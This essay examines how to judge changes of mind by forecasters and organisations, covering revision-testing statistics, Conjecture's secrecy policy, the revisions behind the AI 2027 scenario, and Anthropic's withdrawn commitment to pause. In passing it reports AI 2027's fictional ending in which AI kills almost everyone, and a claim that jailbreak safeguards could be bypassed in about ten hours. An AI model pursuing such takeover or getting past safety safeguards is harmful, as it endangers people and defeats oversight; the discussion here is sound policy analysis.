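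A forecaster whose revisions usually continue in the direction of the last one is probably taking in news too slowly. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus tested for this by examining successive forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in a particular year. In many of the series he examined, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them.

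Suppose news justifies raising a forecast from 30 per cent to 40, but the forecaster closes only 60 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The published figures will be 36, 38.4 and 39.4. A reader who knows this habit can predict the second and third revisions from the first.

A forecaster who was afraid to admit a large change might publish these figures, but so might one with no such fear. Atanasov and colleagues cite Ward Edwards's 1968 conclusion that people tend to change their estimates in the right direction but not by enough. Edwards was describing how people process evidence, not what they are willing to say.

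A group's average estimate can move slowly even when each member revises all at once. If half of a panel hears news in March and the other half hears it in April, the panel's average will move twice in the same direction, although each member made one complete revision. An organisation that averages its staff's estimates can therefore look timid about revising even if none of its staff are.

A rational forecaster can also make a long run of revisions in one direction. Suppose the directors of Tarn, the invented laboratory, forecast whether regulators will approve its medicine within three years, and that in each half-year a medicine not yet approved has a 10 per cent chance of approval. They should start at 47 per cent and, if approval never comes, lower the forecast each half-year to 41, 34, 27, 19, 10 and finally 0. This happens 53 per cent of the time. In the other cases approval comes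 and the forecast jumps to 100 per cent, so the revisions still average zero. Any forecast that something will happen by a certain date, including those behind the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, can fall repeatedly in this way without an error in the reasoning.

Forecasters' slowness to revise in public is weak evidence that they fear criticism, unless the same forecasters revise faster in private. If their private estimates lag just as much, gentler criticism would make little difference to how quickly they revise.

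### Testing forecasts without knowing the evidence

Outsiders often can't tell how far a piece of news should have moved a forecast. Augenblick and Rabin developed a test that avoids this problem by using only the published probabilities. It checks whether, on average, movement (the sum of squared changes in p) matches the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p).

If a forecast moves from p to q, the difference between its movement and its fall in uncertainty simplifies to

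(2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster at p expects q to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero. The difference is positive on average for someone whose forecasts tend to drift towards 50 per cent, and negative for someone whose forecasts tend to drift away from it.

Suppose two forecasters both start at 0.5 and finish at 0.9. The first moves steadily through 0.7, while the second goes up to 0.8 and down to 0.4 on the way.

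| Forecaster | Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Steady | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Steady | Total | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Changeable | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Changeable | 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Changeable | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Changeable | Total | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

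Both forecasters reduced their uncertainty by 0.16, but the changeable one moved about six times as much. Neither path is good evidence that a forecaster is sensible, erratic, stubborn or open-minded.

The steady forecaster, for example, may have been at 0.7 while waiting for a trial result that had a 75 per cent chance of moving the forecast to 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance of moving it to 0.1. The weighted average of these outcomes is 0.7, so the forecaster was rational. The rise to 0.9 gives a difference of −0.08, and the fall to 0.1 would have given +0.24. The two cancel when weighted by their chances. The changeable forecaster's drop from 0.8 to 0.4 could likewise have been rational, if the forecast had a one-in-three chance of falling to 0.4 and a two-in-three chance of rising to 1.

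Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much a single path must move to justify suspicion of irrationality. For a question that starts at 50 per cent and eventually has a known answer, a rational forecaster's movement will exceed 2.07 at most one time in twenty. The changeable forecaster's movement is 0.50, well below that threshold. Reaching it would take about thirteen swings between 30 and 70 per cent. No single path can be too smooth to be rational, because a slow climb may just mean that a small daily risk never materialised.

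With many paths, the lucky and unlucky cases should cancel out. The tester averages the differences over all the steps and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only if the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take six paths like the changeable forecaster's, or 38 like the steady one's.

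### What the test finds, and what it misses

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people, using data from the same series of tournaments. Movement was 20 per cent greater than the fall in uncertainty, so on average these forecasters changed their minds too much. Errors in recording their beliefs would have had to be implausibly large to explain this. The habit was also fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

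This seems to conflict with the finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped. The two analyses used different samples, and Atanasov's simulation scored only final forecasts, but both findings could be true even of the same person. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who give too little weight to what they already knew change their beliefs more than they should and still end up less certain than they should be. They would do better to give old evidence more weight, which criticism for changing position would not necessarily teach them.

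The tournament data show no general reluctance to revise, at least where accuracy earned recognition, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would have revised less if a newspaper had mocked them for changing their forecasts.

A forecaster can revise too little without being afraid. The baseball website Fangraphs uses an algorithm to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play. Across 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7 per cent less than they should have, given how much uncertainty fell. An algorithm has no reputation to protect, so the shortfall must come from how it turns events into probabilities.

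The test also misses some conduct that worries critics. If Tarn's directors publish an honest estimate six months late, their figures will still pass, because they look the same as those of a forecaster who received the news six months later. Directors who ignore a whole category of evidence can also pass.

Organisations that publish only an expected date give outsiders even less to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. Moving Tarn's expected approval date from 2031 to 2029 would be a minor adjustment if its directors had thought approval might come at any time in the next forty years, but a serious reversal if they had been nearly certain of 2031. Readers can tell which it was only if the directors published a range or probabilities with the original date.

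## Two disputes over changed views: Conjecture and AI 2027

Outsiders judging a change of mind in AI safety usually have no record of probabilities to check. In 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture, a London company founded in late 2021 to do AI safety research. They complained, among other things, that its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had gone from championing open research to strict secrecy. From 2025, readers and newspapers made related complaints about AI 2027, a scenario whose authors later changed their forecasts. Neither dispute involves a clearly broken promise, so in both cases the critics may have been punishing people for updating.

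### From open models to secret projects

Before Conjecture, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a research community that released language models for anyone to use. In June 2021 he argued that such releases would help safety researchers. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model that it believed was the largest of its kind available to the public. Five months later, Conjecture published rules for keeping its research secret.

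Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers "infohazards", meaning information that could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work. The company labels each project secret, private or public. By default, a technical project starts as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable, and only the people on a written list may know about it. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job. Conjecture justifies these rules by calculating that if 30 people each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

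The critics thought the policy might not last. They pointed out that Leahy had wavered before. In 2019 he planned to release his own copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, was persuaded to wait, and released it a week after OpenAI released the original.

When a reader questioned this part of the critique, the critics replied that changing one's mind in response to new evidence is commendable. But they objected that Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other with little new evidence or public explanation, and that he had sounded very confident. They also suggested that he might have been following his incentives, since EleutherAI's supporters rewarded openness and his later colleagues were more cautious. They advised treating the secrecy policy as a short-term stance, although Conjecture often cited it as a reason to trust the company more than its rivals.

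The commenter replied that organisations make radical changes all the time, as OpenAI did when it created a profit-making arm and stopped publishing its models. The commenter thought Leahy had moved in the right direction, and that it was "cynical and unfair" to hold an update against him because it made another change seem more likely.

### Conjecture's answer

Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It complained that the critics had treated Leahy's publicly admitted mistakes as signs of low integrity. One such mistake was his 2019 claim to have matched GPT-2. He later acknowledged that his measurements were wrong and that he had mixed test data into the training data.

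The critics were entitled to count the original claim against him, but not the admission. They partly accepted the complaint and edited their text to make it clearer that he had owned up. They also kept a public log of their edits that marked where they had changed their own views.

On openness, Conjecture said only that the critics had treated a nuanced question, whether to release small models before "Chinchilla", as rash behaviour. Google DeepMind used Chinchilla in 2022 to show that a smaller model trained on more text could beat much larger ones. Conjecture did not explain why the timing mattered, but it may have meant that small models looked less dangerous before anyone knew how capable they could become.

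Leahy had given a fuller explanation in an online discussion before the policy came out. He said EleutherAI had never released everything and had always weighed the benefits of each publication against the risks. He also said the group had found it difficult to contain dangerous information in an open community. Conjecture would therefore keep its models private by default and release some case by case, with advice from outside researchers, while EleutherAI would carry on as before. He called this "a bit of a change".

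### How well the four objections hold up

The critics overstated the objection about evidence. Leahy had run into difficulties handling dangerous findings in EleutherAI's open community, which was a reason to try a different approach even if nothing else had changed. His circumstances had also changed, because he expected Conjecture's research to find ways of making AI more capable. A person can sensibly publish modest models at one organisation and guard new methods at another. However, outsiders couldn't check how serious the difficulties at EleutherAI had been, so they had to take much of this on trust.

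The critics were also partly wrong to say that he had explained little. His comment gave the reasons for Conjecture's policy, and the policy itself lists several considerations, including the claim that research needs better coordination than EleutherAI could offer. But his comment did not address his 2021 argument that releasing large models helps safety research, so readers could not tell whether he had abandoned it or still accepted it but thought the risks had grown.

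Stated confidence is worth checking, because a confident person needs much stronger evidence to justify a reversal. A Bayesian who drops from 60 per cent confidence to 40 needs evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if the old view is false as if it is true. Dropping from 95 per cent to 5 requires evidence that is 361 times as likely. Someone who makes the larger move on slight evidence was overconfident either before or after it.

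The critics' example of overconfidence was Leahy's 99 per cent estimate that AGI would arrive by 2100. That estimate may have been too high, but it wasn't about openness. To show that he had changed his position on openness too easily, the critics needed statements of how sure he had been about it. He denied ever having favoured publishing everything.

Incentives justify some suspicion of a changed view, as they did when Kirsten Gillibrand changed her position on guns, but they are weak evidence here because some group rewards nearly every position in AI. Secrecy also hurt Conjecture. The same critics said they could not properly evaluate its new research because it withheld the details, and they recommended that nobody fund the company until it addressed their concerns.

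The advice not to count on the policy was sound even if all four objections fail. The critics believed Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it, and Conjecture's text provides for a quarterly review. The claim that organisations reverse themselves all the time supports this advice, since it applies to any company's revisable policy. It also weakens the case against Leahy in particular, because if most companies would eventually drop such a policy, his record adds little to what outsiders should already expect.

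Conjecture had nevertheless invited people to hold it to the principle that organisations like it should have rules against leaking dangerous information. It said it was publishing the policy partly "to encourage accountability", and added "shame on us if we break this principle". Relaxing a particular rule after a review would have been a change of strategy, but publishing a dangerous finding without the approvals the rules required would have broken a commitment.

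In August 2026 Conjecture's website still had a version of the policy, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), but that is not evidence that staff still follow it. It also does little to prove the critics right or wrong, because they had said only that another reversal would not be surprising, and they would have welcomed one that revealed more of Conjecture's research. The original policy gave Connor Leahy, whose changes of mind worried the critics, the role of coordinator with access to every secret. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led the company until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

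One participant in the same discussion changed position more easily. They had called the critics' recommendation against working at Conjecture unjustified, but after a few exchanges they decided it was appropriate and only needed different wording. They described this as a substantial change. The person they had been arguing with was pleased, and nobody seems to have held it against them. But they had no company to defend, and nobody had relied on their earlier opinion.

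### A scenario with a year in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most programming in early 2027 and improves itself, far exceeding the best humans by the end of that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The AI 2027 team started work more than a year before publication, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By the time they finished, his median had moved to 2028. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo has said that the team considered pushing the story back about a year but decided against it, partly because the change would not have affected the story's implications. They disclosed his later median in a footnote.

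The title was still defensible as a statement of the most likely year, or mode. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event will have happened. The two can be years apart, and new evidence can move one without moving the other. An invented forecaster might revise like this:

| Year in which AGI arrives | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
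| 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 16% |
| 2028 | 15% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 7% | 6% |
| 2031 | 5% | 5% |
| Later or never | 33% | 47% |

The mode is 2027 in both the old and new forecasts. The median, the year when the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent, moved two years, from 2029 to 2031. A reporter who compared the old mode with the new median would mistakenly report a four-year delay.

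### Eight years of revisions

The best record of the real revisions is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation lists their past medians for AGI. The main entries are these:

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
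| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No new figure |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Kokotajlo never stated the first two figures in his column. In 2018 he gave a 30 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40 per cent. The medians of 2070 and 2050 in the later record are rough estimates derived from those answers. The increase of ten percentage points appears there as a change of twenty years, because small revisions can move the median a long way when much of the probability lies in the distant future.

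His forecasts also refer to different milestones. In November 2020 he gave 2030 for a "point of no return", a figure the table omits, and in November 2023 he gave 2027 as the date when AI could automate 99 per cent of existing remote jobs. Anyone could reasonably expect these on different dates from AGI.

Both men gave reasons for many of their later changes. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He said he had probably found it convincing because of events such as slowing gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In November 2025 he said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

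Lifland started out sceptical because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In 2022 he cut ten years from his median after AI improved much faster than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035. He couldn't fully remember why, but he thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, a reason few forecasters would volunteer. He may have been learning from what they knew, or drifting towards their views as participants in the accountability experiments did.

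The median forecast for AGI can move back just because time passes without it, much as waiting lowered the forecast of an approval at Tarn, the invented laboratory. Suppose the chance of AGI is 13 per cent in every year that it has not yet happened. The chance that it does not happen within five years is 0.87⁵, or about 50 per cent, so the median is always about five years away and moves back by a year every year. The forecaster's opinion has not changed, even though they look like a prophet who keeps postponing the end of the world.

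Kokotajlo's opinion did change. If 2027 means mid-2027, his median moved later by almost three and a half years during 2025, and the passing of time could explain about one of those years. It is hard to say whether the rest was the right amount, because the test that compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls requires probabilities, not a series of medians.

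### Forecasts for different milestones

The project also forecasts when AI will automate programming, and at one point it changed the milestone it used. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. In the later model, his median for an "automated coder" was 2032. Because the automated coder is the easier milestone, his forecast for automating programming had moved later by more than two years.

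Subtracting one milestone's median from another's can also give a misleading estimate of the gap between them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an automated coder is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12 years away, and that AGI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 9 years later, however long the coder takes. The median wait for the coder is 4 years, and the median gap between the coder and AGI is 2. But the nine possible totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 11, 13, 13, 14 and 21 years, so the median wait for AGI is 11 years. Subtracting the medians therefore gives a gap of 7 years instead of 2. Lifland's medians for the two milestones were three years apart, in 2032 and 2035, yet he told AXRP that his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years.

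The same effect makes the project's website easy to misread. Its forecasting model can display the date produced by setting every input to its median, which would be 6 years away in the example. It can also run many simulations and take the median result, which would be 11 years away.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. In the same interview, recorded after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Lifland said that impressive recent results might move his median for AGI from 2035 to 2034, and his date for the automated coder at least a little earlier. His median for superintelligence, a higher milestone than AGI, was about 2036. The AI Futures Project published another update in April 2026.

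### A delayed doomsday

When the later dates became known, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. The word "delays" did not fit, because Kokotajlo does not control when AGI arrives and had not promised it for 2027.

The AI Futures Project accused these outlets of several errors. Some implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, which they never were. The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the old mode with a later result of a different kind. The same four mistook dates calculated from Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's view, because the website displayed Lifland's by default.

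These mistakes make a large difference. On Lifland's account, Kokotajlo's median for AGI became two years later after publication, moving from 2028 to 2030, while his most likely year moved only from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median gives a delay of about three and a half years. Also mistaking Lifland's median for Kokotajlo's gives a delay of more than seven years.

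The project accepted some responsibility, saying the comparison was hard to get right because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It had labelled the dates on the website as Lifland's, but it switched the default to Kokotajlo's because he was better known and journalists would assume the dates were his. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027 and published tables that separate modes, medians and milestones.

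### Whether the authors had sounded too sure

Some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Lifland has said that the scenario's pace was at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so he gave events about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast. A reader who saw only the title would have guessed a much higher probability.

One critic told Lifland that more disclaimers would not have helped, because a detailed story with a date, graphs and long technical appendices looks like serious academic work regardless of its foreword. The critic thought the dates actually rested largely on guesses, and worried that if nothing dramatic had happened by 2028, the public would dismiss concern about AI as it had dismissed the predicted apocalypse of 2012.

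Lifland called the worry very reasonable. He said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or taken the time to move the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median had changed. He also thought the forecast summaries should have been clearer about how much the forecasts depended on guesswork. He disagreed that the guesses were arbitrary, because the authors had spent far longer on the subject than almost anyone else and had some record of successful forecasts.

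The appendices added to the confusion by leading many readers to assume that a mathematical model had produced the year 2027. Kokotajlo said that the team had first chosen the year from his median forecast, which rested on broader arguments and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling helped move his median to 2028. He said they would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland estimated that the timelines model took about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario.

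Of the complaints people can make about a reversal, overconfidence fits AI 2027 best, though it applies more to the presentation than to the stated probabilities. The authors described their uncertainty in the text and gave a later median in a footnote, but readers remembered the title. The Reserve Bank of Australia had a similar problem when the date 2024 got more attention than the conditions attached to it. A title with a year in it is also hard to update, because the authors can revise a forecast in a sentence but would have to rewrite the whole story to move its events. They had reasons to accept this drawback. Lifland thinks that a concrete story feels more urgent than an abstract argument and that more people finish it, and AI 2027 received attention at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. The project's later scenario, AI 2040, also has a year in its title.

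### Whether criticism slowed the revisions

Some of the criticism improved the forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson had led him to problems in the timelines model, and that the team had adjusted it after a long critique by a writer called titotal, though he thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The AI Futures Project attributes Lifland's July 2025 move from 2031 to 2033 partly to corrections to the model. Johnson and titotal were criticising the model rather than anyone's change of mind, so their success is no evidence that attacking people for reversals helps.

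The press coverage came closer to attacking the reversal itself. The authors responded by explaining their figures better and kept revising them. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, before AI 2027 made him widely known, but it moved at least three times between AI 2027's publication and January 2026. If publicity had made him afraid to revise, he would probably have revised less often. But his job now included publishing forecasts, and his team had built a new model, so he might have revised even more often if nobody had mocked him.

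The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret. During 2025 both men moved towards later dates, as sceptics had urged, and they may have been responding to the evidence, the sceptics or both. In 2026 Lifland then leaned towards earlier dates, which he would have had no reason to do if he had only wanted to placate the sceptics. But an earlier date also makes the original scenario look better, so this change doesn't prove that he was judging independently either.

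One delay is well documented. Kokotajlo said publicly in February 2025 that his median was 2028, but in April his team published a story set in 2027. Judging by what Kokotajlo and Lifland have said, the delay came from having to rewrite a long and detailed document, which gentler criticism would not have sped up.

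## Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's critics think they can point to a clear broken promise, which Conjecture's critics and the readers of AI 2027 could not do. From September 2023 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and on 24 February 2026 the company withdrew it. But some of the harshest critics thought Anthropic was right to drop the commitment, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, accepted that the company had given people the wrong impression of it.

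### What Anthropic wrote about pausing

Anthropic (2023) announced the policy as a way to manage catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft.

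In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic described its commitment "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The commitment would apply whenever Anthropic could build more capable models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic added that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

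Anthropic also told readers that the policy was unfinished. In version 1.0, it compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it" and wrote of "iterative commitments", meaning it would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Readers therefore had more reason to expect Anthropic to add to the policy than to remove what it had already written.

The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to competition only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's example was a reckless bad actor who was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

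Version 2, from October 2024, contained a much broader escape clause in section 7.1.7. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

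Anthropic kept the commitment itself, and in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) it still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), it could deploy or store a model that was far enough below the thresholds or that already had the ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic relaxed one requirement the same month it put the ASL-3 protections into effect. Its security measures no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing a model. According to Anthropic's notes on the revisions, it had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement.

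### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) no longer contains the language that implied a pause. It also separates what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Many of the stronger safeguards now appear under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". These include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

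| Version | What Anthropic undertook to do | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones |
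| 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep its ASL-3 protections and publish its goals and risk assessments | Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead |

The new publications are a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

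Anthropic said it withdrew the commitment because its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky gave a different emphasis in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the main reason for the change was to correct design flaws. He attributed the difference in emphasis to people at Anthropic having understood the policy's goals differently from the start. The two explanations are compatible, but outsiders who had taken the policy as a promise now learned that its makers had not agreed on its purpose.

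### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had helped to invent such policies in 2023, working with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He says they wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a new version of its policy the next month.

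He had always thought of the original policy as a first attempt. It frustrated him that people treated it as a "sacred cow" and saw any loosening of it as dishonourable. If he had known they would react this way, he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy at the start. He thinks this kind of reaction makes people afraid to make or admit mistakes, and reluctant to change what isn't working.

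Karnofsky's critics could reply that a less ambitious policy might have been better, because Anthropic could have kept it. His argument is more persuasive about admitting mistakes. A company that expects outrage over any revision has a reason to leave a bad rule in place and quietly stop taking it seriously.

He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, which could still mean objecting to it, but without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since this revision had taken about a year of hard work. He would like future revisions to be somewhat difficult, though less so than this one. But outsiders cannot see how hard it is to change a policy inside a company, so that difficulty gives them little assurance that a commitment will last.

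He bases much of his case on experience with the old policy, which he thinks worked well when it set a difficult but achievable target. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. That required cooperation from teams with different managers and priorities, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. Habryka doubted that this was much of a success because he thought a determined attacker could still get past the safeguards in about ten hours. Others in the discussion replied that his example concerned a chemical weapon that the safeguards did not cover, and he conceded that he might be wrong.

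Karnofsky says the requirements expected at ASL-4 and ASL-5 had a worse effect. People understood them to mean protecting models from state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to achieve such security in that time without something close to a pause. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came. He also thinks the focus on stolen weights may have distracted from ordinary security work.

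He doubted that a pause would help, because there is a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that pausing then would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but does not trust anyone to specify the conditions in advance.

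One commenter was surprised that so few people had mentioned money. Anthropic's leaders stand to become extremely rich if the company goes public, and the commenter noted that Karnofsky would benefit through his marriage. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, and some are easy to check without trusting him, such as his claim about whether a company can protect its models from the best-resourced states. Anthropic quoted a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

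### When a commitment biases the judgement that triggers it

Karnofsky also said that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. The policy would have required a pause or slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and he thought such a declaration could have been extremely damaging to the company. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

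This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose that Tarn, the invented laboratory, has promised to stop selling any model that can design new poisons. Its latest model is right on the line, so any reasonable test has an even chance of putting it on the safe side. If the directors accept the first result, the chance that they carry on selling is 50 per cent. Now suppose they accept a reassuring result at once, but treat an alarming one as a reason to design a better test. If they allow themselves up to three tests, the chance becomes

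1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

Every test was fair, and every analyst reported the result honestly. The bias came from choosing which results to recheck, because the directors have more reason to recheck an alarming result when it would harm them more.

Anthropic would lose a lot by pausing, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence first but has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. Under the old policy, it was hard to separate the decision to pause from the assessment of danger. Unless Anthropic used the escape clause or changed the policy, it could avoid a pause only by concluding that its models were below the threshold or its safeguards were good enough. Under version 3.0, it can report that the risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

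Anthropic's conduct fits Karnofsky's account. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which were manageable, while still unsure that it needed them. Karnofsky felt the pressure over the later thresholds, where Anthropic might have had to pause for years. But this is one insider's description of how the work felt, offered in support of a change he wanted, and he did not identify a published assessment that the pressure had altered.

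A LessWrong user called aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same account. Aysja argued that if a company feels pressure to understate risks when admitting them would harm the company, people should doubt its ability to govern itself. In aysja's view, Anthropic had instead removed the source of that harm. The conflict between safety and commercial success would remain, and nothing would now stop the company from deploying a very unsafe model.

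Karnofsky replied that he had meant the ordinary psychological pressure that makes people reluctant to admit they were wrong, and that this did not imply a failure of governance. But the usual remedy for that reluctance is to let somebody else judge. Anthropic could in principle have kept the commitment to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had met the conditions for it. Karnofsky thinks sufficiently independent reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's staff know many people in AI safety and may become major donors to the non-profits that could do the reviewing.

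Version 3.0 also has some triggers. According to Williams and Freund, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other companies. An outside party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the published text. These consequences are much milder than a pause, so Anthropic should be less tempted to avoid them, but it still decides whether the conditions apply.

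### What employees told people

Despite the revision clause, Habryka reported that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. He had been asking them about an earlier promise that he thought Anthropic had broken. In almost every conversation, he said, they called that promise vague and the policy an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. Some told him that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

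Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been clear and consistent. Someone else questioned this, because Karnofsky had written a report promoting "if-then commitments", in which a company promises particular safeguards if its models reach particular capabilities. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such commitments to work mainly by influencing governments, and that he had suggested escape clauses in the report.

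Habryka's main public evidence is an exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the document. Habryka objected that the security measures were just a list of things Anthropic could do, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger granted that this made the commitment fairly weak, but he insisted that Anthropic had committed to pause under certain circumstances, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would cause a pause.

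After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that he had only been correcting a mistake about the policy's text, which did state its conditions, and had not been discussing whether Anthropic might change them. Habryka found this unconvincing and compared it to telling a worried user that a website's privacy policy rules out sharing private messages, then rewriting the policy a week later and sharing them.

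Hubinger's comments are weaker evidence than Habryka suggests, because Hubinger never said that the conditions would stay the same and had conceded that the commitment was limited. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and Hubinger answered in terms of commitments. A reader who wanted to know what the company would do could reasonably have felt reassured.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, provided better evidence. He thought the Hubinger quotation was a bad example, but said that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and said he was among those who had acted poorly. Thomas had little reason to exaggerate, since he was criticising himself and his employer while defending the new policy.

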